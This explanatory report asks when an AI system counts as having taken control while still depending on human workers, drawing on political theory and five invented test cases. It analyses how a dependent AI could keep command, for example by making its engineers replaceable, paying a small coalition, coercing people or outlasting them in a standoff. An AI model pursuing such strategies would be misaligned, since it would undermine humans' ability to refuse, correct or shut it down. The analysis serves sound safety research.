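# When an AI system counts as having taken control: dependence on humans, redundancy and the definition of takeover

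## What it means to take control, and five test cases

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain power over the world that humans held before. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, have mostly argued about whether a takeover is likely and how it would happen. They have paid less attention to what would count as one. This makes it hard to say whether AI systems could have taken over while people still build, power and repair the machinery they run on.

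Suppose an AI system gives orders to ministries, banks and armies, and officials and soldiers carry them out, including the orders they dislike, but the system would shut down if its electricians stayed home. Has it taken control? The electricians seem to have a veto over the system, yet they apparently keep coming to work and obeying it.

Ajeya Cotra researches whether AI systems could take over the world. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it was plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. But she also found it confusing what counts as takeover, which is part of why she prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

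### What a running AI system consists of

A modern AI model is stored as a file of weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. Anyone with access can copy the file, but it does nothing on its own. To run the model, software has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic that produces each word of the output.

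Companies that run models at scale use clusters of thousands of GPUs. *FailSafe* (2025) notes that these clusters depend on elaborate networking, storage and power equipment. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives a similar list of physical infrastructure: data centres, optical networks, power and energy systems, cooling, and telemetry (the sensors and data feeds that show operators what the equipment is doing).

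A single running copy can be small, though. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a commercial service running about 150 copies of various models at once, each typically using no more than the eight GPUs in one server. The service restarted failed copies about 46 times a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes, and most of the failures left the hardware usable.

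Restarting does not fix every failure. *LUMEN* (2026) sorts failures by whether they begin in a chip (overheating, memory errors), in a whole server (a crash or a power event, which takes down every chip inside) or in the network between servers. *Leto* (2026) makes the distinction that bears on human labour, between failures after which the same hardware can resume work and failures that first require a reset, repair or replacement. A restart fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

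For the rest, someone often has to replace a part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a training run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them from hardware failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every half hour. The training figures overstate how fragile a running system is, because training ties all the chips into one job that a single fault can stop, whereas a service that loses one of 150 copies still has 149. Even so, the number of working chips will fall if nobody repairs or replaces them.

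The electricians in the puzzle stand for a wider group of people who keep data centres running. CBS News lists data technicians, electricians, heating and cooling specialists and maintenance staff. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* adds critical facilities engineers, who look after the chillers, generators and backup batteries, and reports that Google expects 200 permanent full-time jobs at a 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, writes that Oracle's sites typically have more than a thousand people each as operations grow. He is a senior vice president at Oracle and is promoting data centres to the communities near them, so his figure should be treated with some caution. The shortage of electricians that Fortune (2026) reports mainly affects building data centres, not running them.

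Much of that group works far from any data centre, running power stations, the grid and the factories that make replacement chips. Planned Obsolescence lists what AI systems would have to do for themselves to keep growing without humans, on something like today's hardware: mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up giant buildings to hold the chips, and build new sources of power. Cotra thinks AI systems clearly lack these capabilities today.

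### The ordinary meaning of takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales defines takeover in its usual sense, as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes much the same event in terms of motive. If AI systems have goals that conflict with human interests, they may prefer a world they fully control, and may choose to completely disempower the humans who are trying to control them.

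*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, sets a higher bar. It defines "defeat" as a world where AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky also considered the simplest version of the puzzle, that humans could just unplug the servers. He granted that this would make things harder for the AI systems but did not find it very comforting, because he expected a large population of them to find some way to secure themselves against shutdown.

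The ordinary meaning leaves out much that people worry about. Bales sets aside cases where a human group uses AI to seize power, and cases where AI makes the world so complicated that humans struggle to understand or steer it. Both would disempower people without an AI system seizing power. A separate term, human disempowerment, is useful for humans losing the ability to shape their own lives or the direction of society, whoever or whatever benefits.

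In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, an institution can lose control without anyone else gaining it. For example, a court flooded with fake AI-generated evidence gets worse at deciding cases, but no AI system becomes more powerful. They also argue that control can be partial, and that it depends on who has it and at what level. A government might lose control of its benefits software but keep control of the army.

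Conversely, AI systems could gain power without humans losing any. Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. But gaining illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, is itself a loss for them. Bales distinguishes domination from two other ways humans could lose out: incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent day-to-day lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI system that paid people well for their work might disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating people.

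An AI system could take control without anyone dying. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints, each of which needs its own argument. They allow that people could be permanently disempowered and still survive, and even prosper materially.

### Command, independence and durability

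"Seizing power" still runs together three properties that need not occur together.

A system has command if people and institutions carry out its decisions even when they oppose them. Opposition is essential to the definition because, if everyone likes an adviser's suggestions, nobody can tell whether the adviser has command until somebody objects to one. Command is close to Bales's power-over, except that he counts the ability to control people as power over them, whether or not anyone uses it.

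An AI system is independent if it could continue after humans stopped working for it. This requires the right machinery as well as enough intelligence. Planned Obsolescence describes a world in which AI systems could run power plants by operating robots, but humans still do the job. If all the humans in that world died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time.

Durability is the ability to survive deliberate attempts to remove or disable the system. It usually comes from redundancy, which means having spare copies, sites, suppliers or workers so that losing one does not stop the whole system. Recovery from accidents is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because accidents happen more or less at random, while an enemy chooses what to attack.

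Independence and durability are easy to confuse. A fully automated data centre that could run for ten years without a human visit might still fall to one missile. A system with copies in forty countries might be extremely hard to destroy and yet need a night shift in every one of them. (The two do overlap at one point: if all the night shifts walked out on the same day in order to bring the system down, that would be a withdrawal of labour and an attack at once.)

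Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems could have command without independence, because they are capable enough to get power over humans but not so capable that human labour is useless to them. He admits the zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower humanity might have little to gain from keeping people at work. But he also mentions a version that seems easier to believe, in which a system is strong in the abilities that win power and weak in some others. For example, it might be excellent at strategy and persuasion but poor at fixing chillers.

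### Five test cases

The five cases below were invented for this report and are not forecasts. They are deliberately simple, so that a proposed definition of takeover must either include or exclude each one.

*The escaped system* has copied itself out of its developer's computers and runs on servers it rents from several hosting companies. Nobody directs it, and it commands no institution. It pays its bills, and the hosting companies' staff keep its servers running without knowing what is on them.

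In *the ruler with human staff*, an AI system makes the decisions for governments and armies, which carry them out despite objections. It runs at many sites, and the people who run its power supply and make its chips obey it.

*The ruler on one site* has the same command, and people maintain its machinery in the same way, but it runs in a single data centre with no backup elsewhere.

*The obedient automated economy* is a set of AI systems, robots, mines, factories and power plants that could carry on if every human died. It does what humans tell it, including shutting down.

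In *the unplanned handover*, companies, courts, ministries and households have each passed decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better. Many different systems now make most of the important decisions, and no single one is in charge. None of the systems sought power. People still do much of the physical work, but they cannot take the decisions back. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that roughly this kind of process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial social systems.

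| Case | Command | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The escaped system | No | No | Partial: it survives the loss of one server, perhaps not a coordinated search |
| The ruler with human staff | Yes | No | Yes if it loses a site; open if its staff refuse together |
| The ruler on one site | Yes | No | No |
| The obedient automated economy | No | Yes | Yes against outsiders; it shuts down when its owners say so |
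| The unplanned handover | Yes, but spread over many systems | No | Yes: people cannot remove the systems as a group |

The table leaves out whether anyone sought the power. The ordinary meaning of takeover requires that someone did, and the unplanned handover differs from the ruler with human staff on this point. The table also leaves out power that a system has but doesn't use. The obedient automated economy gets a "no" for command because it obeys, but on Bales's view of power-over, it also matters whether it could stop obeying.

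### Why the answer matters

The definition of takeover most obviously matters in forecasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by David Dalrymple, who put human extinction some 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. The same person's beliefs about AI thus give dates roughly a decade apart, depending on which event is being forecast. Similarly, someone who thinks takeover requires independence cannot date it before self-sufficient AI, while someone who thinks command is enough can. These two people could agree on every technical question and still give very different probabilities of takeover by 2030. Laws and company policies complicate this further because they mostly use the term "loss of control", and not always in the same sense.

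The definition also determines what to watch for. Cotra suggests that an AI system trying to take over soon would be taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could look out for. That is sensible if independence is what counts, and observers would then watch robots, chip plants and power stations. But the ruler with human staff might never take such a step. To catch it, observers would have to look at ministries and military headquarters, and ask whether officials can still overrule the systems that advise them. If durability is what counts, they would look for other signs, such as copies of the system on servers that nobody monitors.

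Finally, what people believe about takeover may affect what they do. If the ruler's staff hear that AI has already taken over, they may conclude that refusing to work is pointless, and by giving up they would help make it true. If they hear that no AI system can be in control while humans run the power stations, they may see no urgency and keep working past the point of no return, after which humans can no longer prevent or reverse the outcome.

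## The view that an AI dependent on humans has not taken control

One answer to the puzzle of the electricians is that the AI system has not taken control, because the electricians can turn it off. On this view, whoever can stop a system has the final say over what it does, even if ministries and armies are carrying out its orders. The system is like a manager who has made every decision unsupervised for years, but whose employer could still dismiss him at any time.

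### The total-control test

An old exchange on an internet forum includes a simple version of this view. Someone asked whether an AI would have taken over if its wishes, rather than the majority's, settled every public decision. In the example, three quarters of people want more money for one proposal and a quarter want more for another, and the money goes wherever the AI wants. Most people don't know the AI exists, because it is spread over many unremarkable pieces of software. One reply was that an AI has taken over when it has total control. By that standard, an AI that could turn all the world's production to making paperclips has taken over, even if it never does so, but one that can only get lawmakers to subsidise paperclips has not.

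This test concerns what the AI could do, whether or not it does it. Paperclips are a good example because almost nobody would want the world's production to go into them, so people who made them at the AI's direction would clearly be obeying it rather than agreeing with it.

If the ruler with human staff gives the paperclip order, factory workers, lorry drivers and power-station engineers would have to carry it out and give up their own food, heating and medicine. If they can refuse, the AI fails the test. Even if they all obey, workers who produce nothing but paperclips will starve, and the AI's power supply will fail soon afterwards. An AI that needs people has to spend part of the world's production on keeping them alive, whatever it would prefer.

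Taken literally, though, the test is too strict for anyone to pass, because even a fully automated AI would have to set aside some production for spare parts. A fairer test is whether the AI could use all production beyond its own upkeep for its own ends. Feeding the workers might then count as upkeep, like oil for a machine, and the result would depend on whether the workers could refuse.

Another reply in the exchange was that control is a matter of degree. Someone's control over a resource can be measured by comparing what would happen to it under the different decisions they might make. A prisoner has some control over his own body, but less than a free person has. The AI ruler with human staff would score very highly on this measure. Someone who thinks the AI has not taken over can accept this but hold that "takeover" refers only to the far end of the scale.

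### Rulers who need obedience

People made this argument about kings long before anyone made it about AI. Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* around 1552 to understand why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and relies on some subjects to spy on and beat the others, so they can free themselves without fighting him if they stop serving him. The English translation, *Anti-Dictator*, reads, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." La Boétie also compared tyranny to a fire that dies when it runs out of wood, and a data centre running on generators similarly shuts down when it runs out of fuel.

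He made an exception for nations that have lost a war, which may have to obey force. The exception would apply to an AI that had weapons it could use without human help.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards as men, by what they believed. An AI that commands human armies depends in the same way on what its soldiers believe. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt's view that only robot soldiers, by removing the human factor completely, could change this. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) explains that Arendt saw power as the human ability to act together and did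 not count violence alone as power.

Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, broke the ruler's dependence into six sources of power:

- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- material resources, including transport and communications
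- sanctions, meaning the punishments the ruler can use.

Sharp thought that all six sources of power depend on cooperation, and that rulers who want more detailed control need more help to get it. In his view, rulers lose their power if enough people withhold that help for long enough.

An AI would differ from Sharp's rulers on at least one of these sources, since it could supply much of the skill and knowledge itself. A king who loses his engineers loses their expertise as well as their labour, whereas a capable AI might be able to tell untrained replacements what to do. But it would still need those replacements to do the physical work, such as repairing a generator.

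Otto Barten gave the modern version of the argument in a forum comment. He wrote that intelligence needs society to become powerful, and that society will only help an intelligence aligned with it. He added that the argument is less relevant when some humans cooperate with the takeover. That is a large exception, because in the case of the ruler with human staff, many people cooperate, willingly or not.

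### Power as the other side's dependence

Rulers and their subjects need things from each other, but neither La Boétie nor Hume offers a way to compare the two needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed one in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that saying someone has power means little unless one specifies over whom, and he complained that researchers treated power as a personal attribute.

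Emerson defined A's dependence on B using two quantities. It rises with how much A wants what B supplies, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere, allowing for the cost of doing so. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. His central claim is that each side's power equals the other side's dependence:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA} \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

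Here $P_{AB}$ is A's power over B, and $D_{BA}$ is B's dependence on A. The difference $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$ is A's power advantage, which is negative if B has more power. Emerson left it to experiments to determine exactly how wants and alternatives combine, so the equations give the direction in which power shifts when something changes, but not the size of the shift.

This partly supports the view that a dependent AI is not in control, because people have, by definition, some power over an AI that needs them. But those people may need the AI even more, which weakens the view. Emerson also denied that power cancels out when two parties depend on each other equally. If both depend heavily, each can have a great deal of power over the other.

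He used children at play to show how the balance can shift. Two children who have only each other to play with are in balance. If a third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them, the one with the new friend has an alternative and will slowly come to dominate the other, even though the other hasn't changed. For an AI, the new friend could be a second fuel supplier, or a robot that can do an electrician's job.

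### A city and its AI

Suppose an AI runs on several generator-powered sites near a city. Drivers from the city deliver the fuel, and the tanks hold enough for three days. The AI runs the city's food supply, and homes and shops hold enough food for ten days. The AI gives an order that the drivers can't accept. They stop delivering fuel, and the AI stops the food supply in response.

The sites shut down after three days, when the city still has food for another seven. The AI can work this out in advance, so it has a strong reason to give way before the third day, while the drivers only have to wait.

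If the tanks instead last ten days and the food lasts three, the shelves are empty on the third day, when the AI still has a week of fuel. The margin is now 3 − 10 = −7 days, and the drivers have a strong reason to give way. The AI needs the drivers just as much as before, in the sense that it will stop without them, but it can now wait longer than they can.

Adam Smith described the same imbalance in eighteenth-century wage disputes in Book I of *The Wealth of Nations*. An employer could usually live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workers could not last a week without work. Smith accepted that in the long run each side might need the other equally, but for the employer "the necessity is not so immediate".

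Comparing stocks leaves out what happens after one side runs out. In the first version, the city outlasts the AI and then has seven days to start distributing food without it. If people need thirty days to learn to run the warehouses, they will still run out of food on day ten. An AI that knows this might refuse to give way, expecting people to restart it before the food runs out. However, people can keep refusing for some time after their food is gone, while a generator stops when it runs out of fuel.

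Either side can also try to change the numbers. Emerson listed four ways an unbalanced relation can move back towards balance, and most apply here. In the second version, where the city is weaker, people could learn to need less of what the AI supplies, or find another source by growing food or running the warehouses themselves. They could also cut off the AI's alternatives by persuading drivers in neighbouring cities not to sell it fuel. The fourth way is to make the stronger side want more of what the weaker side supplies. Among people, giving someone status often does this. It is less clear what would work on an AI, except perhaps letting it expand onto more machines that need human maintenance.

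Brian Martin (1989) argues in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that a community is better placed to resist if it can feed and shelter itself without much outside help. Meanwhile, the AI could reduce its dependence on humans by buying larger storage tanks, signing up a second supplier and building robots.

### The objection that no human ruler ever ruled

The main objection to the view is that it implies nobody has ever taken control of a country. Every ruler has depended on farmers, soldiers and tax collectors who could in principle have refused to cooperate.

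Hume thought that no authority could be complete. The sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose new taxes, while the king of France could impose new taxes but would have found it dangerous to take people's lives or fortunes. It would be odd to conclude that neither ruled. A contributor to the online discussion *What do you imagine when you imagine taking over the world* makes a similar point about Napoleon: if he appointed his brother king of some territory, he might not have been able to stop him from making a bad decision he was set on.

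The same contributor distinguishes Napoleon's kind of control from a "cartoonish" kind, with nanobots, mind control and near-total surveillance, and considers the cartoonish kind the one to fear from AI. It seems like a mistake to count only the cartoonish kind as an AI takeover, though someone defending the view could consistently do so. An AI with Napoleon's kind of control over every country at once would be an emergency, and people would need a word for what had happened.

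A better reply is that an AI depends on humans for its very existence, whereas a king needs his subjects only to keep his office. A king whose subjects stop obeying loses the throne, but he can still flee, hide and raise another army. Napoleon escaped from exile on Elba and ruled France again for a few months. An AI that loses its electricity cannot plan, bargain or recruit anyone, because it needs working chips to do any of these things.

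An AI that depends on human work also needs that work continuously. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee points out that much of this work has to be done in particular places, so a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine. He and Cotra disagree widely about how many people would be needed. Lee thinks an AI could theoretically run a whole society through humans wearing cameras and earpieces that told them exactly what to do, but he doesn't think the humans would put up with it, or at least he hopes they wouldn't.

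The difference this reply identifies between AI systems and kings is real, but it supports the view less than it first seems to. A dictator with failed kidneys will die within weeks if nurses and technicians stop running his dialysis machine. He depends on their work to stay alive, but nobody would conclude that he doesn't rule. He is safe because he can replace any nurse who refuses, and because the nurses are afraid of him. Needing people in order to exist makes a refusal more damaging but no more likely.

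The comparison with a starved king's death is also imperfect, because anyone with enough chips and a copy of the AI's weights can restart it after a shutdown. Not all of its workers could stop it quickly, either. Drivers who withhold fuel might shut down a site in days, but a refusal to work at a chip factory would take much longer to matter, because the chips already installed would keep running until they failed. In Smith's terms, the AI needs both groups, but it needs the drivers more immediately.

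### The objection that nobody can use the veto

People who could stop an AI together by refusing to maintain it may be unable to stop it alone. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 technicians and needs 700 of them to keep running. If one refuses an order, the AI dismisses her and carries on. At least 301 would have to refuse at the same time to leave too few to keep the data centre running.

In Emerson's terms, the AI hardly depends on any single technician, because it has 999 others, but it depends completely on all of them together if it can't hire replacements. By his equations, each technician therefore has almost no power over the AI, while the group has a great deal. The group only has this power if it can act as one, as what Emerson called a "collective actor". He gave the collective organisation of labour as an example of how such an actor forms.

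Sharp concedes that when a ruling minority is united and its subjects have no organisations of their own, the subjects "can be dealt with one by one". Hume gives a reason why this can be so effective. A tyrant's own physical strength reaches only a short way, and the rest of his power rests on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Each technician may obey because she expects the other 999 to obey, even if all of them would rather refuse. Smith thought employers had an advantage in disputes partly because there were fewer of them, which made it easier to act together, and a single AI would not have to coordinate with anyone.

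Martin's criticism of Sharp is mainly about this gap between what people could do in principle and in practice. The employees of a factory could in principle leave and start producing somewhere else, but the other site belongs to someone, the police evict them and the company hires new workers. Workforces are also split by status, skill, pay, gender and ethnicity, and a regime may have won some workers' loyalty with special favours. Martin thought Sharp's theory served activists better than its rivals, but his examples make it hard to believe that a ruler's need for people's labour always means they can withdraw it.

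Someone defending the view can answer that Emerson defined power as a potential, which exists even when nobody is testing it. This is a good answer to the claim that an unused veto is worthless, but it doesn't help if the veto is unusable. Twenty years of obedience would look the same in either case, though the technicians' response to a terrible order might show which it is. If they would walk out together when the AI told them to starve their own city, they have been limiting what it could do all along. If they couldn't do so even then, the objection succeeds. Judging which is more likely depends largely on the evidence from strikes and mass refusals.

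The veto could also weaken even if the fuel, the food and the number of technicians stayed the same. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a process in which people change their own values so that meeting a powerful party's demands is less painful. The other party may remain just as powerful. La Boétie thought custom was the first reason people serve, because those who have always lived under a master come to see it as normal. People who could have refused an AI's orders at first might no longer think of refusing after thirty years.

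The view therefore needs to be amended to say that an AI that depends on humans has not taken control as long as those humans could really refuse together and could live with the consequences. This is much more plausible than the simple version, but it means that dependence alone is not enough to settle whether an AI has taken control.

### Which of the five cases would count

On the simple version of the view, an AI has taken control only if it has both command and independence. None of the five cases is a takeover, because the AI lacks at least one of these in each.

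The hosting companies' staff could cut off the escaped system if they knew where it was. The ruler on one site is the easiest ruler to stop, because a single maintenance crew could do it. On this view, the ruler with human staff has not taken control either, since its staff could stop it by jointly refusing to cooperate. In the unplanned handover, no single system could redirect the world's production to its own ends.

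The obedient automated economy is harder to classify. People have the final say only because the system obeys them, and if it stopped, they would have no labour to withhold. It is still more natural to say that the system has not taken over yet, because a system that would obey an order to stop is not really able to turn everything to its own ends against people's wishes. Someone applying the paperclip test strictly might say that it has already taken over, because it has the machinery to turn everything to its own ends and the test doesn't require that it ever does so.

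Under the amended version, the ruler with human staff would instead count as a takeover from the moment its staff could no longer refuse together, even if all of them were still at work. The unplanned handover is less clear. People have lost the ability to take decisions back, so they may no longer have the final say, but no AI system has gained total control.

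## The view that an AI can rule through people it needs

A dictator on dialysis needs his nurses every week and still rules. Someone who thinks an AI can take over while depending on humans can say that it might be in the same position. On this account, control depends on whether people carry out the AI's decisions. Needing their work makes the AI's position less secure, but it doesn't put anyone else in charge.

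This fits Ajeya Cotra's suggestion in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could keep control while still depending on people, though she doesn't argue for it at length. She thinks they couldn't kill everyone before becoming self-sufficient without also destroying themselves. But she adds that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the machinery for them. In that case, their control over people would come before their independence and help produce it.

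This leaves open how an AI could keep control of people who could switch it off. Political scientists have studied a similar question about human rulers, who also lose power if the people they depend on abandon them.

### Supporters who are essential but replaceable

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of those people whose support keeps the leader in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the selectorate at the death of Richard I of England in 1199 as 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was close to the whole electorate, since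 almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. The ruling elite could therefore easily replace a disloyal supporter.

A rival who wants to win over a member of the coalition can promise her a place in his own. Once in power, though, he will choose the people he gets on with best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the model, her chance of a place is W/S. If that is small, she would probably lose her privileges for good by switching sides, so she stays loyal and the leader doesn't have to pay her much.

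Suppose the ruler with human staff needs 1,000 engineers and has £1 billion a year to spend on them, so it could pay each one up to £1 million. A rival AI, which would have the same budget if it took over, offers each engineer the full £1 million for the first year. After that it will keep whichever 1,000 engineers suit it best and pay them what the old ruler paid, because it will then be in the old ruler's position. Each engineer looks ten years ahead and assumes that her own defection would bring the rival to power.

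If her salary is now p pounds a year, staying loyal is worth 10p to her. Defecting is worth £1 million plus a W/S chance of earning p in each of the other nine years. She stays if

$$10p \ge 1{,}000{,}000 + 9p\,\frac{W}{S}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \ge \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10 - 9W/S}$$

If only these 1,000 people can do the work, W/S is 1 and the AI has to pay each of them the full £1 million. If 2,000 people can do it, W/S is 0.5 and about £182,000 each is enough. With 100,000 candidates, the AI has to pay each worker about £101,000, which leaves roughly nine tenths of its budget for other things.

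The AI needs 1,000 engineers in all three versions, but in the last two it doesn't need these particular ones. The first thousand spare engineers cause most of the fall in salary. An AI could therefore greatly weaken its engineers' position without building any robots, perhaps just by opening a large training college. For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect leaders who only want to stay in office to prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. The coalition's members prefer a selectorate not much larger than the coalition, so the engineers should oppose the college.

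The theory doesn't fit an AI perfectly. It treats all supporters as interchangeable, but if only a few hundred people can repair a certain machine, the AI can't replace them quickly and they could demand a lot. The theory is also about supporters who leave one ruler for another, and it explains much less about engineers who stop work together because they want no AI ruler at all.

Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that the number of people an AI needs would affect how it rules. They imagine a leader with 1,000 dollars, who can either divide it among supporters or buy something worth 20 dollars to each person in the country. Ten supporters would get 100 dollars each, so they would prefer the money. A hundred supporters would get only 10 dollars each, so they would prefer the public good. An AI that needed millions of workers might find it cheaper to provide clean water and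 good hospitals than to bribe them individually. It would also be less secure, since leaders with large coalitions lose office more often. But it would be odd to deny that such an AI was ruling just because it governed well or might lose power.

An AI that runs at only one site can also count as ruling, even though a single missile could end its rule. Every human ruler has had only one body, and people regard a king as king without waiting to see whether he survives.

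### Why needing people is a reason to rule them

Bales asks why an AI system would want power over people. He distinguishes power-over from power-to, which AI systems could gain without humans losing any. He thinks these are confused in the argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to. Money and machines help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to want them, but this doesn't by itself give it a reason to control anyone.

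To repair the argument, Bales gives two reasons why a system seeking power-to might also want power over people: it could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Both reasons apply strongly to an AI that depends on humans. An AI that needed no human work and had nothing to fear from humans would have neither reason, and might not try to rule them. So dependence is compatible with rule, and also gives an AI a motive to rule that an independent AI would lack.

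How bad this would be for people is a separate matter. A basketball coach has power over the team, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so nobody would say that he dominates them. On one view, an AI that paid people for their work might be like the coach, as long as the workers were better off. Bales disagrees, because the AI would be using its power for its own ends and the benefit to the workers would be incidental.

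Even so, workers who are dominated in this sense could have pleasant lives. Bales points out that working for an AI might improve someone's daily life, and that an AI could protect itself by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. He thinks the outcome depends largely on how broad and long-term the AI's goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute has no reason to run a civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might try to get as much work out of people as it can and treat even minor interference as a threat.

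An AI could therefore rule a country while most people's lives barely changed, and an observer who expected a takeover to look like a catastrophe would miss it. Shops would stay open, people would go to work and trains would run, partly because the AI needed them to.

Bales assumes throughout, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and gain power and won't care about human flourishing. He himself guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, and he considers the existing arguments for the more extreme claims speculative.

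### Domination by an AI that never gives an order

The account so far concerns an AI that uses its power, but some philosophers think an agent can dominate people without doing so. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In his work on freedom, Philip Pettit treats domination as an ability that exists whether or not anyone exercises it. Robert Sparrow has argued that people should want to avoid being dominated by AI even in this sense.

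Bales thinks the point is fairly easy to settle for AI systems that control the most important military and economic systems. They would plausibly have the ability, and so would dominate people even if they never gave an order. He allows for an exception if the AI systems set up institutions that restrain one another. He then turns to whether AI systems would actually exercise domination, because he finds that less obvious.

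The choice between these two meanings could change the date of a takeover by years. If ability is enough, the takeover happens when the AI becomes able to override people, even if it gives its first unwelcome order much later or never. The obedient automated economy would then already dominate people if it could stop obeying, however helpful it had been. If domination has to be exercised, no takeover has happened in that case.

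Dependence on people makes it harder to tell whether an AI can override them. An AI with a reliable army of robots can be sure that it can, but one with a human army can't be sure until it gives an order the soldiers dislike. So when an AI rules through people, the best evidence that it has power is that it exercises it. This is a practical reason to define takeover by command, even for someone who agrees with Pettit about slavery.

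The unplanned handover is awkward on either meaning, because humanity is disenfranchised but has no single master.

### Is there a Goldilocks zone?

Bales doubts whether the Goldilocks zone exists, because an AI strong enough to rule people might be too capable to need them. If AI improves gradually, it seems bound to pass through the zone, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because there could be many AI systems at different levels of capability. The most capable ones might then decide what happens to humans, and those inside the zone might use other AI systems instead of people as workers.

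This doubt is weaker than it looks because it assumes that only capability determines whether an AI needs people. The power-plant example in Planned Obsolescence suggests that an AI might know how to do a job with robots and still need people because nobody has built the robots. It could therefore be much more intelligent than any human and remain in the zone until it had built enough machines. How long that takes depends on factories, mines and shipping as well as on intelligence.

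The zone could still be very short. If an AI could replace its human workers within a few months of gaining command, people would have little time to use their position, so whether the AI ruled during those months would matter less. If replacing them took twenty years, most of the history of AI rule might take place inside the zone.

### Trade instead of force

Bales also questions whether force would be an AI's best method. A country that wants the products of another country's labour can invade, but trade is often cheaper and safer. An AI that used force would risk people trying to shut it down, with help from whatever other AI systems they controlled. It might do better to pay people for their labour. Bales thinks this would complicate the case for expecting humans to lose power, though he notes that critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative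 of using economic ties to gain power over other countries.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would conquer people as a hostile army would, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would rule them. In selectorate theory, rulers keep power by paying supporters, and payment and force go together. The AI would pay its 1,000 engineers, and also its soldiers and police, who would then use force on everyone else. A farmer whose land the AI's troops seized would still have been coerced, even if the troops were well-paid volunteers.

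Trade would be a real alternative only if the AI traded with everyone it needed something from, and if they could refuse. Bales cites research by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. Having many other trading partners can make war more likely, because each country then has less to lose from falling out with any one of them. This resembles the result about spare engineers. An AI with only one source of copper has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the people who mine it, and a second source weakens that reason.

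Some definitions of AI takeover exclude honest trade. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an outcome as takeover only if misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, end up with effectively all power. It excludes cases where they got that power by paying or trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals. This leaves the case of the well-paid soldiers unclear, because the AI keeps its deal with the soldiers but has no deal with the farmer. It seems more sensible to count that case as takeover, because otherwise an AI could avoid the label by reliably paying its army.

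### Dependence as a passing phase

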